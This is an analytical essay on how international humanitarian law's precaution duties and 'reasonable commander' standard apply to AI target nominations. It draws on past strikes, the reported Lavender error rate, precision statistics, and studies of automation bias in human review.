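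People may also fail to recognise that new information contradicts what they believe. On 29 August 2021, US forces in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in a strike on an aid worker's car. The officer who could approve the strike had heard that the team was "beyond reasonably certain" that the car matched the threat it was tracking. Voss recounts that the US Air Force's inspector general later found that the team had misinterpreted the intelligence and that confirmation bias had contributed. A duty to stop when a mistake becomes apparent offers little protection if everyone treats each new fact as evidence for the strike. One remedy is to have someone outside the team look for evidence against the nomination.

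The information also has to reach someone who can stop the attack in time. During the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, according to Voss, NATO attacked a railway bridge and identified a passenger train on it only after releasing the weapon. Some bombs cannot be diverted after release, but the duty still applies to any bomb that has not yet been dropped. Most contradictions surface earlier and further away, such as when an analyst at headquarters corrects a record two hours before a strike. If staff have already copied the old record into the crew's orders, the correction will have no effect unless the system alerts everyone preparing an attack based on the old record.

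If staff cancel the attack but do not correct the database, the software may nominate the warehouse again the next morning, to a different commander who does not know about the bakery.

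## What a reasonable commander must know before acting

A commander who destroys the bakery without hearing about the analyst's correction has made a terrible mistake, but may not have broken the law. Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. The phrase "reasonable commander" comes from court decisions, legal writing and the statements that states made when they joined the Protocol, not from the text of Article 57. Most of that material is older than AI target nominations.

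### Where the standard comes from

The United Kingdom's statement is one of the clearest. *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998) says that commanders and others who plan, decide upon or carry out attacks have to rely on their own assessment of "the information from all sources which is reasonably available to them". A commander cannot be blamed for missing intelligence that arrived the next day, or that no sensible effort would have turned up in time. But a report that the commander could have obtained with a phone call was reasonably available, even if the commander never saw it. Someone who looks only at a nomination and its score has assessed just one of the sources the statement covers.

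Other states made similar declarations. Australia's, in the Dutch government's treaty database at Overheid.nl, has almost the same wording but leaves out "reasonably". Algeria's, which WIPO reproduces, ties feasible precautions to the information and means available at the time. The British government told Parliament that NATO partners and others had made similar statements (Hansard, 1998). These declarations are states' interpretations, not treaty text, but they agree on the main point that commanders should not be judged with hindsight.

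The main judicial authority is the appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader. Some of his convictions rested on the shelling of Sarajevo in May and June 1992. He argued that the trial judges had relied on the impressions of observers and victims instead of viewing the attacks as a reasonable commander would have beforehand. The case went to the IRMCT, the UN court that took over the remaining work of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In its *Karadzic Appeal Judgement* (2019), the judges adopted much the same viewpoint. They asked whether the attackers "could have reasonably believed that the target was a legitimate military objective", and called a reasonable commander in the attackers' position a useful standard for answering that. They still rejected this part of his appeal and upheld the finding that the shelling was indiscriminate, as recorded in the court's digest,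 *Principle of distinction in the law of armed conflicts* (2019).

The test is a limited guide to Article 57. The judges were deciding whether to uphold criminal convictions, and they were applying the rule of distinction rather than the duty to verify. "Could have reasonably believed" is also a lenient standard, because it describes what a prosecutor has to disprove, and a careful headquarters should establish more than that before an attack.

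### What this commander knew and what a reasonable one would have concluded

The standard is partly subjective and partly objective. The subjective part is what the commander knew, including the reports received and the time left to act. The objective part is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from those facts and what else they would have found out, so an honest belief is not enough if no reasonable commander would have shared it.

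Another incident in the Karadžić case shows how judges can apply the objective part using facts about the event, without needing an attacker's confession. Bosnian Serb forces fired two mortar shells at a football match in a residential part of Sarajevo. The trial judges held that, even if the attackers knew soldiers were present, it must have been obvious that many civilians would gather for a daytime match held during a ceasefire among blocks of flats.

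Actual knowledge can make the standard harder to meet. Two commanders may receive identical nominations for a warehouse, but one of them saw the same system mistake a bakery for a rocket store last week. Approval might be unreasonable for that commander but reasonable for the other. Ignorance is not always an excuse, however. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) treat as a key factor whether the commander knew, or should have known, that the system might wrongly identify something like a school as a target.

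Under this standard, two reasonable commanders could still look at the same file and decide differently without either breaking the law. The Karadžić judges cited the ICRC's commentary, which states that the definition of a military objective "largely relies on the judgment of soldiers".

### Belgrade, Mekele and Kunduz

No court has yet ruled on a commander who relied on an AI nomination. The nearest precedents are strikes based on flawed information from people or much simpler machines.

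The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 killed three Chinese citizens and injured about 15 other people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. The ICTY committee's report traced the mistake to an intelligence officer who had a street address and three maps. None of the maps showed the agency's building or the embassy's current location. The officer worked out the agency's position with land navigation techniques that soldiers use to locate distant or inaccessible points. These techniques give only an approximate location, which is not precise enough for bombing one building in a city.

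Reviewers on the US Joint Staff missed the error because they checked only the coordinates on the target sheet and what an analyst had already put into the database. The committee called this circular. Late in the process, another intelligence officer suspected that it was the wrong building and tried to raise the concern, but it never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

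The committee thought the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The tribunal's prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted the committee's advice not to investigate the NATO campaign (Amnesty International, 2000). The United States nevertheless apologised and agreed to pay $28 million to China and $4.5 million to the families of the dead and injured. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers.

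On 5 June 1998, during the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, Eritrean aircraft sent to attack the airport at Mekele dropped cluster bombs on a neighbourhood around a school. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award* (2004) applied Article 57 and held Eritrea liable because two bombing runs had missed the airport so badly that they showed a lack of essential care, and because Eritrea had not taken appropriate action afterwards to prevent a repetition. The Commission held Eritrea liable without finding that it had aimed at civilians. It also accepted that the pilots and ground crew were inexperienced, and that someone might have loaded inaccurate targeting data into the aircraft's computers.

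The decision to strike near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, depended on a single informant. On the night of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters seized two fuel tankers, which then got stuck on a sandbank in a river. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base nearby, ordered American aircraft to bomb them. Infrared video showed a crowd around the tankers but not who was in it. An Afghan informant said by telephone that they were all insurgents, and repeated this each time Klein's staff asked, at least seven times. The pilots offered to make a low pass first to scatter the crowd, but Klein declined. Villagers had come to collect fuel, and the bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians.

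German federal prosecutors closed their criminal investigation in 2010 after finding that Klein was convinced no civilians were present. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims for compensation. It held that German state liability law did not cover military operations abroad. It also held that Klein had not culpably breached his duties, because he had used the reconnaissance available to him and could not have recognised the civilians. A father who lost two sons took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), that court found Germany's investigation adequate but did not decide whether the strike was lawful.

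The repeated phone calls are the weakest part of the case for Klein. Suppose an informant says "only insurgents" 80% of the time when that is true and 20% of the time when it is false, and the odds start even. One such report raises the probability to 80%. If seven independent informants all gave that answer, the odds would be more than 16,000 to one. But seven calls to one informant who has misjudged the crowd leave the probability close to 80%. Asking again can catch a mistranslation or reveal that the scene has changed, but it does not add an independent observer. A commander similarly learns little by running the same nomination through the same model seven times.

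### When relying on other people was acceptable

Nobody in these cases expected the person who ordered or carried out an attack to redo everyone else's work. The bomber crew over Belgrade had no sign of a mistake and could not check a street address from the air. Klein at least questioned his source and compared the answers with the video. Relying on others was easiest to defend when the work was someone else's job, nothing visible suggested an error, and the person relying on it made the checks they could. The Joint Staff reviewers are harder to defend, because checking was their job and they compared the target with its own paperwork.

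However, these decisions give a state less protection than they seem to. The Belgrade report was advice to a prosecutor about possible crimes. Most of the Kunduz litigation concerned personal guilt, German liability law or the quality of an investigation. Mekele is the only one of the three cases in which an international body ruled on whether a state had taken feasible precautions, and it ruled against the state.

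The committee's reason for excusing the senior leaders in the Belgrade case also does not apply to the state. A general may be able to say that another agency identified the wrong building, but the government cannot, because the CIA and the US Air Force both belong to the United States.

### What to know about the software

A commander who approves an AI nomination relies on engineers, testers and database staff, most of them strangers. The commander does not need to understand the code, any more than a pilot needs to know how to build a radar. The mistakes in Belgrade suggest what a commander does need to know.

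The navigation technique was sound for other purposes, so the commander has to know what the software is for. The maps were out of date or incomplete, so the commander also needs to know where the records behind the nomination came from, how old they are, and whether the "second source" on the screen draws on the same database as the first.

The commander should also know the conditions under which the system was tested and whether this target falls within them. A list of known failures is especially useful because staff can check for a specific error, such as mistaking a bakery for a rocket depot, which an average accuracy figure doesn't allow them to do.

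Not every commander has to know all this personally. It is enough if someone on the staff can answer these questions and the commander asks them. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, note that commanders already have a duty to seek reasonably available information and may not rely unreasonably on subordinates' assurances. They extend this duty to software. A manufacturer's brochure should count for even less than a subordinate's word, because the manufacturer wants to sell the product.

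Armies have not yet settled how commanders should check AI target nominations in practice. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, says that published Australian doctrine has no settled standard for AI-derived targets. In the article's hypothetical case, an officer has 90 seconds to decide on a recommendation from an ally's model with a confidence score of 0.94, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, the score, the model's name and a flag showing where the data came from, and that the commander acknowledge each one. For some strikes, a second officer would also have to approve.

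Reading the score aloud would make it harder to overlook but would not help the commander interpret it. The most useful proposal is for the legal officer to ask whether the target is distinguishable as lawful based on staff verification "independent of the AI". This is one of five questions, which leaves six seconds for each, too little time to investigate a warehouse. The procedure therefore works only if staff have already found the answers and the legal officer is reporting them. If no one can say what the system was built for, or what evidence exists apart from it, a reasonable commander should treat the nomination as an unverified tip.

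### Is software like a staff officer?

Commanders trust staff officers every day without redoing their work, and they may be tempted to trust software the same way. Scharf and Bazzy encourage the comparison by calling AI systems "digital subordinates" that commanders should train and monitor much as they do people. They use "training" to mean designing and testing the systems to comply with the law and correcting their errors.

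Software is in one respect easier to trust than a captain. An army can run a system on 10,000 buildings whose use it already knows and count the mistakes, which it cannot do with a captain. The software will also perform as well at the end of a night shift as at the start.

A commander also trusts a captain because the captain can explain a judgment under questioning, may mention something odd that nobody asked about, and has a career to lose. A language model can produce a fluent explanation of a target's score, but that explanation may not match how the targeting program calculated it. A captain's blind spot also affects only the targets that captain reviews.

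A report from an allied intelligence service is a closer analogy. The commander sees a conclusion and a reliability grade but usually cannot question the source. Staff can learn from experience how good the service is on certain subjects, and they look for corroborating evidence before anyone bombs a building based on its reports. They should treat an AI nomination the same way. The comparison also fits the officer in the Australian scenario, who is relying on another country's system.

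### Overriding a machine's warning

Software can also be used to warn commanders against an attack. For example, a program might compare each approved target with recent images and flag signs of civilian use. A reasonable commander has to take such a warning into account because it is information from an available source, but the law does not require the commander to follow it.

How much weight a warning deserves depends on the tool's record. Suppose the staff's checks leave a 90% chance that a warehouse holds rockets. In tests, the warning tool has correctly flagged 80% of civilian buildings and wrongly flagged 10% of real targets. Of 1,000 such warehouses, 900 would hold rockets and 100 would not. The tool would flag 90 of the rocket stores and 80 of the civilian buildings. A warning therefore lowers the chance that the warehouse holds rockets from 90% to 90 in 170, or about 53%.

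More than half of this tool's warnings are false alarms, and officers who see them every day may learn to dismiss them. But each warning reduces a fairly confident judgment to nearly even odds. Overriding one without a reason would be unreasonable on almost any view, and the false-alarm rate is not a good enough reason. A good reason would be evidence the tool did not have, such as a reliable report from that afternoon that fighters were unloading rockets.

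Rejecting an AI target nomination may put the army at a disadvantage, but unlike overriding a warning, it does not put people at the target at risk from the commander's own bombs. An army that demands a written justification for refusing nominations, but not for overriding warnings, is applying the requirement to the wrong decision.

The United Kingdom holds that the duty to cancel an attack binds only people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. On that reading, a junior analyst who sees the warning but cannot stop the aircraft has not breached the duty. The officer who had doubts about the building in Belgrade was in much the same position. The commander's own arrangements therefore matter more, because the people who notice mistakes often cannot call off a strike.

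### Whether routine use will lower the standard

Woodcock and Dorsey worry that AI will change what counts as reasonable. If every headquarters approves targets quickly, based on what a screen shows, a commander who does the same will look normal. More civilian deaths could then pass as reasonable mistakes, even though the speed of the process helped cause them. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces struck about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in recent operations, or about one every 70 seconds.

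The worry is well founded as a prediction about behaviour, because military lawyers learn what is reasonable partly from what armies do, and few courts ever examine these decisions. But a common practice can still be unreasonable. The British declaration refers to the information reasonably available to commanders, however little of it other commanders read. If a whole force stops checking the dates on its records, that practice is unreasonable, and a lawyer can say so by pointing to the information that everyone ignored.

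Better software could raise the standard for what a commander is expected to know. Ten years ago, an analyst's note about a bakery might have sat in a separate system where nobody could find it before the attack. If a search tool can now find it in seconds, the note is reasonably available, and a commander who does not look has less of an excuse. An army that praises its software for bringing all its data together would also struggle to argue that a commander could not have known what the data contained.

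In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner (2024) argues that AI will make the law itself more objective. Vestner describes the reasonable commander standard as relatively subjective, leaving commanders and soldiers a good deal of discretion. But software needs precise instructions. Before engineers can build a system that applies a rule on doubt, for example, someone has to decide how much doubt triggers it. Vestner expects such decisions to make vague legal terms clearer over time.

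A written threshold could be a real improvement on an officer's sense that a target "looked right", which is hard to examine afterwards. Lawyers can criticise the threshold before anyone uses it. A system that records what was on the screen could also show what a commander knew, provided the army keeps the records. Scharf and Bazzy warn that if a system has changed since a strike, investigators may struggle to work out how it behaved at the time.

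Still, a precise standard can be a bad one. An army could set its threshold at 0.6, apply it to everyone and call every strike above it reasonable. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, sees this danger in the numbers armies already use, such as preset cutoffs for expected civilian casualties, and argues that AI could make commanders rely on them more. A cutoff is easy to apply, but it doesn't show who is in a particular building on a given night. Vestner, Woodcock and Dorsey could therefore all be right, because the standard could become clearer and lower at the same time. A court should therefore treat an army's threshold as evidence of what the army decided, and examine separately whether it was reasonable.

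### Mistake, breach and crime

If an attacker strikes the wrong target after taking feasible precautions and reasonably believing the target was lawful, nobody has broken these rules, however many people died. If the attacker did not take those precautions, the state has breached its obligations and owes compensation, even if no one proves that any individual meant harm. The Eritrea-Ethiopia commission later put a monetary value on the damage in Mekele, MyJoyOnline reported.

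A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind, which under the ICTY committee's test means at least recklessness. The International Criminal Court defines the crime of attacking civilians more narrowly. Under the elements set out by the Case Matrix Network, the accused must have intended civilians to be the object of the attack. Neglected precautions can still matter at trial, because the Network lists failure to seek precise information about a target as one kind of evidence that points to an attack on civilians.

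The strike on the bakery could fall into any of these categories, depending on what happened beforehand.

| Before the strike | Breach by the state? | War crime by the commander? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff checked new images and a second source, and nothing suggested a bakery | No | No |
| An analyst's note about the bakery was in another database, and the commander had no reason to suspect it existed | Probably, because the state had the information and could easily have passed it on | No |
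| The screen showed a six-year-old record, and the commander had time to ask for a newer one but did not | Yes | Not if this was carelessness; possibly, if the commander saw the danger and ignored it |
| An analyst told the commander that the building was probably a bakery, and the commander attacked anyway | Yes | A strong case where recklessness is enough, less certain at the International Criminal Court |

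The second case is likely to be common with AI. Information can be spread across so many people and systems that the state as a whole knows about the bakery, but no single person knows enough to be guilty. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that tracing who had which information will also become harder. In their view, relying on records known to be outdated is arguably reckless rather than a genuine accident. That is persuasive for an official who knew the records were outdated and let staff keep using them, but less so for a commander whom nobody told.

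Scharf and Bazzy want to extend criminal liability by adapting two existing doctrines. They accept that an operator who strikes the wrong building on faulty AI advice meant to hit a different one, so the case depends on whether relying on the advice was a reasonable mistake of fact, given the system's known limits. They reject strict liability, which would convict people without proof of fault, because international criminal law has traditionally required a guilty mind for serious crimes.

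Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty if they should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent them. Treating software as a subordinate would bring in this lower standard of fault. But the doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and software cannot commit one because, as Scharf and Bazzy accept, it has no intentions. If the humans involved all made honest mistakes, the commander had no crime to prevent.

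The other is accessory liability. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader, of helping a group that attacked the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons knowing what the group was likely to do. Scharf and Bazzy argue that someone who knowingly deploys a dangerously unreliable system, including a programmer or procurement officer, could similarly be an accessory. But Katanga's group set out to commit crimes, whereas a targeting cell trying to destroy rocket stores has no criminal purpose for anyone to assist.

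Their proposals therefore work best where someone in the chain already intends unlawful attacks, or knowingly accepts them if a court applies a lower standard than intention. They do little about the careless approval of a bad nomination, which is the more likely failure. Their article covers distinction and proportionality but not precautions, and a careless approval has legal consequences for the state mainly under the rules on precautions.

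## What an error rate measures, before and after human review

A commander who asks how reliable the nomination software is will probably hear a percentage, such as "90% accurate". That percentage depends on which total the testers divide the system's mistakes by, and the same mistakes can look more than thirty times rarer with one total than with another. The percentage also usually describes the software alone, before anyone has reviewed its output. Approving the strike on the suspected rocket store because the software is "90% accurate" may therefore look more careful than it is.

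### What the percentage counts

Suppose software examines everyone in a territory of 1,000,000 people, 20,000 of whom are fighters. It flags 80% of the fighters and, by mistake, 1% of the civilians.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Civilians | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 25,800 | 974,200 | 1,000,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of civilians whom the system wrongly flags. Here it is 9,800 out of 980,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of nominations that are correct, which is 16,000 out of 25,800, or 62%. The other 38% is the false discovery rate. The system also misses 4,000 of the 20,000 fighters. That matters to the army, but it doesn't help a commander judge whether a particular nomination is right.

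The commander needs to know the system's precision, the share of its nominations that are correct, because the person on the screen is one of the 25,800 people it flagged. A supplier could truthfully say that the system wrongly flags only one civilian in a hundred. A commander might take this to mean that one nomination in a hundred is wrong, when about 38 in a hundred are. "Accuracy" can mislead even more. In technical use it usually means the share of all decisions that are correct, including the decisions not to flag 970,200 civilians. By that measure this system is 98.6% accurate, and a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

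Precision is so low because of the base rate, the share of real targets among everyone the system examines. Civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1, so even a small percentage of civilians is a lot of people. If engineers cut the false positive rate to 0.1%, the system wrongly flags 980 civilians and its precision rises to 94%. But if the army uses the improved system in a district of 100,000 people with only 500 fighters, it will flag 400 fighters and about 100 civilians, and precision will fall to 80% even though the software's error rates haven't changed.

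Precision can also be high because a system nominates very few people. If there were 20,000 fighters and the system flagged only 100 people, 99 of them fighters, it would be 99% precise but miss the other 19,901 fighters.

Legal writing doesn't always use these terms as engineers do. Wolf at one point defines the "rate of false positives" in terms of non-targets that a system wrongly classifies as targets, which sounds like the engineers' false positive rate. But Wolf's worked examples count wrong nominations as a share of all nominations, which is the false discovery rate. One false positive in 100 therefore means, in Wolf's examples, that 99 nominations in 100 are correct, while with a manufacturer's quoted false positive rate of 1%, the correct share could be 62 in 100, as in the table.

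### Lavender's reported 90%

The best-known error rate for a nomination system comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that the system was correct about 90% of the time. After this check, about two weeks into the war in Gaza, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

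In a statement to the Guardian, the Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called the tool "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify each target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also argues that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, citing later reporting by the Washington Post. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. But even if the officers described the 90% figure accurately, a commander would have learned less from it than it seems.

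Because the sample came from people Lavender had selected, the figure is an estimate of precision. The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If 10% of them were marked wrongly, that is 3,700 people, or about 0.16% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. An army could describe the same performance as one wrong nomination in ten or as one wrongly marked person for every 600 or more residents.

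The checkers worked for the army that wanted the targets. They could still have been right, and probably nobody else had the intelligence they needed. But unless the sample included people Lavender had not selected, the checkers knew that Lavender had selected everyone they checked, which makes their results less convincing than those of a blind check.

A bigger problem is that it is unclear what the checkers were checking for. +972 Magazine describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere says that the remaining 10% were not members of its military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, including its police and civil defence. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Suppose checkers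 confirmed 270 of 300 people as affiliated with Hamas, but 27 of those were civil defence workers who took no part in the fighting. Only 243 of the 300, or 81%, would then have been lawful targets.

The check may also have missed cases in which the strike hit the wrong person. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, who then died in the strike. If the checkers asked only whether the named man belonged to Hamas, they would have counted such a nomination as correct. If they relied on the same phone records as the software, they might not have noticed that someone else had the phone. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools that Israeli forces used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. Checking a tool's output against the same faulty data would not reveal the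 fault.

Chance also limits the precision of a sample this size. If 270 of 300 sampled nominations were correct, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 300, or about 1.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of 90%. A slightly more exact method puts the accuracy rate between roughly 86% and 93%. Among 37,000 people, that range implies between about 2,600 and 5,200 wrong nominations. A sample of 3,000 would narrow the range to about 89% to 91%, but a larger sample doesn't help if the nominations were checked against the wrong question.

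The system in use may also have differed from the one that staff checked. On days without enough targets, the senior officer said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". In a hypothetical example, 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 90% of them are militants. Lowering the threshold adds 10,000 people, of whom only 60% are militants. The 90% figure no longer applies to the whole list, which is now 80% correct, and for a commander looking at one of the new names the figure is 60%.

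### Why error rates change

Even if the threshold stays the same, an error rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. In 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental target-recognition program whose performance collapsed after a small change in conditions. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, engineers had trained it to find a single missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly overhead. A Defense One article, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, put its real success rate at about 25%. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so we can infer little about current systems from the size of that drop. But the program's confidence gave no sign of the problem, so a commander watching the screen would have had no reason to worry.

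War can change a system's error rates even if nobody alters the software. The improved system finds 80% of the fighters, wrongly flags 0.1% of civilians and is 94% precise. If its profile treats frequent changes of phone and address as suspicious, the false positive rate might rise to 0.5% as families flee the fighting. The system would then flag 4,900 civilians, and its precision would fall to 77%. If the fighters also learned what gave them away and stopped changing phones, the system might find only 40% of them. It would flag 8,000 fighters and 4,900 civilians, and its precision would be back down to 62%.

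An army's success can lower precision too. If half the fighters are dead or have fled while the civilians remain, the system has fewer fighters to identify correctly and just as many civilians to flag by mistake. Precision can rise if civilians leave and fighters stay. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that there were already fewer civilians in northern Gaza when Israeli ground forces entered, which would have raised the base rate of fighters there.

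Errors also fall more heavily on some groups than others. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a militant's old phone. Suppose the improved system wrongly flags 0.1% of civilians overall but 5% of the 10,000 who are close relatives of fighters. Those relatives make up about 1% of the civilians but account for 500 of the 980 wrong nominations. A commander who knows that a nominated man is a fighter's brother should therefore not rely on the 94% figure.

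An army can keep measuring the accuracy of nominations as conditions change. Checking a fresh random sample of 300 nominations, at half an hour each, takes 150 analyst hours. A sample that size is large enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, but not from 90% to 88%.

#### Why language models have no single rate

An image classifier that detects launchers does the same task every time, so testers can count its errors. A language model might be used to summarise reports about a warehouse, rank fifty targets and draft the case for a strike, all in one day. It will make different mistakes in each task, and some are hard to count. For example, it is unclear how to score a summary in which every sentence is true but an analyst's note about a bakery is missing. The output also depends on how the user words the request and which documents the system retrieves, and it may change when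 the supplier updates the model.

In *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Shoker and Dorsey say that American forces used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. This goes further than Defense One's account, in which Claude did not directly recommend targets. Shoker and Dorsey describe the models as brittle, open to manipulation and capable of confident errors. Companies mostly test them in controlled, static conditions, which reveal little about how tired people in a hierarchy use them under time pressure. Shoker and Dorsey therefore want states to test the model together with its data, interface and operators, the command structure and the pace of operations.

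Testing the whole targeting process makes sense because the outcome that matters is an attack on the wrong target, and the same model can contribute to many more such attacks in one headquarters than in another. But narrower tests are still useful. Staff could give a fixed version of a model 500 target files and ask whether each contains evidence of civilian use. If experienced analysts have already established the answers, the test produces a real error rate, but only for that question, that wording and that version of the model.

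For some outputs, nobody can measure an error rate by the time the commander needs one. According to an article from the Army War College, the usual signs of reliability, such as data quality and calibration, help least with plans, predictions and judgments of the enemy's intentions. If a model predicts that fighters will move rockets into a warehouse tonight, nobody can check the prediction beforehand, and the strike may prevent anyone from checking it afterwards.

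Figures about speed can also be mistaken for evidence of reliability. Shoker and Dorsey discuss a Pentagon report on AI tools meant to protect civilians. In an army exercise, the tools reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97%. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy.

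### What human review removes

Human review can reduce the share of wrong nominations before anyone attacks. The size of the reduction depends mainly on the detection rate, Wolf's term for the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch. Suppose a system produces 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers mistakenly reject 5% of the 900 correct ones.

| Review | Wrong nominations approved | Correct nominations approved | Share of approved nominations that are wrong |
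|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Catches 30% of wrong nominations | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| Catches 90% of wrong nominations | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

In either of the last two cases, an army could truthfully say that a human had reviewed every target. The weaker review still prevents 30 mistaken attacks, but 45 of the 75 nominations it rejects were real targets, so three out of five rejections are wrong. A commander who sees only that figure might conclude that the reviewers are getting in the way.

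Reviewers can be very good at catching one kind of error and still miss others entirely. Reviewers of Lavender's nominations reportedly checked whether each target was male or female. If 100 of 1,000 nominations were wrong and five of those 100 were women, this check would catch at most those five, leaving 95 errors among 995 approved targets, or 9.5%. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that he had "zero added value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval.

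#### A quick look and an independent check

A reviewer who applies Wolf's plausibility test to the suspected rocket store will see trucks coming and going at night, as at a real rocket store. But the software picked the building because of those trucks, so the reviewer is likely to make the same mistake. The reviewer can get evidence the software did not use by checking the bakery's delivery schedule or calling the analyst who watches that part of town.

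Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. If two reviewers each catch 30% of the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, 49 of every 100 wrong nominations get past both. If they look at the same screen and are misled by the same images, as many as 70 may still get through.

Even a thorough check can miss errors if it relies on the same source as the software. If half the wrong nominations come from out-of-date records, a reviewer who consults the same records might catch none of those but 90% of the others. That would leave 55 of every 100 errors, and about 6% of the approved nominations would be wrong. If the reviewer caught 90% of every kind of error, 1.2% would be wrong.

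The reviewers may also lose their independence over time. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after they stopped using it. In one experiment the errors did not decline once people were working alone, and the bias also affected their answers to ambiguous cases. An analyst who has spent a month approving nominations may similarly have learned to identify rocket stores the way the software does. Hiding the score would not undo that, so an analyst who hasn't been using the system should sometimes check the nominations.

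### Experiments on over-trust

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on a machine's output. Their experiments give some idea of how often reviewers miss errors, but few have involved soldiers, and none of those described below used real target nominations.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one in a laboratory with 135 people and one online with 423. Participants saw rapid sequences of images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of the images had been marked. A robot that had warned them it could make mistakes then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and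 from 65.0% to 41.3% online.

These results are alarming because the advice was worthless, but the task was much harder than most reviews. The markings had disappeared, so participants could not check them again, and those who followed the advice against their first judgment had been less confident to begin with. Participants were also more reluctant to reverse a judgment that someone was a civilian than one that someone was an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble military target identification and call for tests with trained personnel.

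Kahn and colleagues came closer to that by comparing 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers measured reliance on the AI in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. These higher rates are a better guide to how often people detect errors, because they exclude trials with no error to detect.

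The cadets did well, but they failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the public. This may show only that they were confident in their first answer, but in a headquarters the same stubbornness could lead an officer to ignore a correct warning that a building is a bakery. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the source of the advice as thoroughly tested. Trusting a tested source more would be sensible in real life, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. Telling reviewers that a system has passed its tests may therefore make them less likely to catch its remaining errors.

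Studies of doctors have found both worrying and reassuring results. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. For 12 of the 40 cases, the researchers deliberately supplied a wrong AI rating. When the rating was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If target reviewers behaved similarly, even very experienced reviewers would miss more than half of the wrong nominations.

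The results were much better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts who made their own estimates before seeing the AI's. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate was higher among cases in which it was wrong. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

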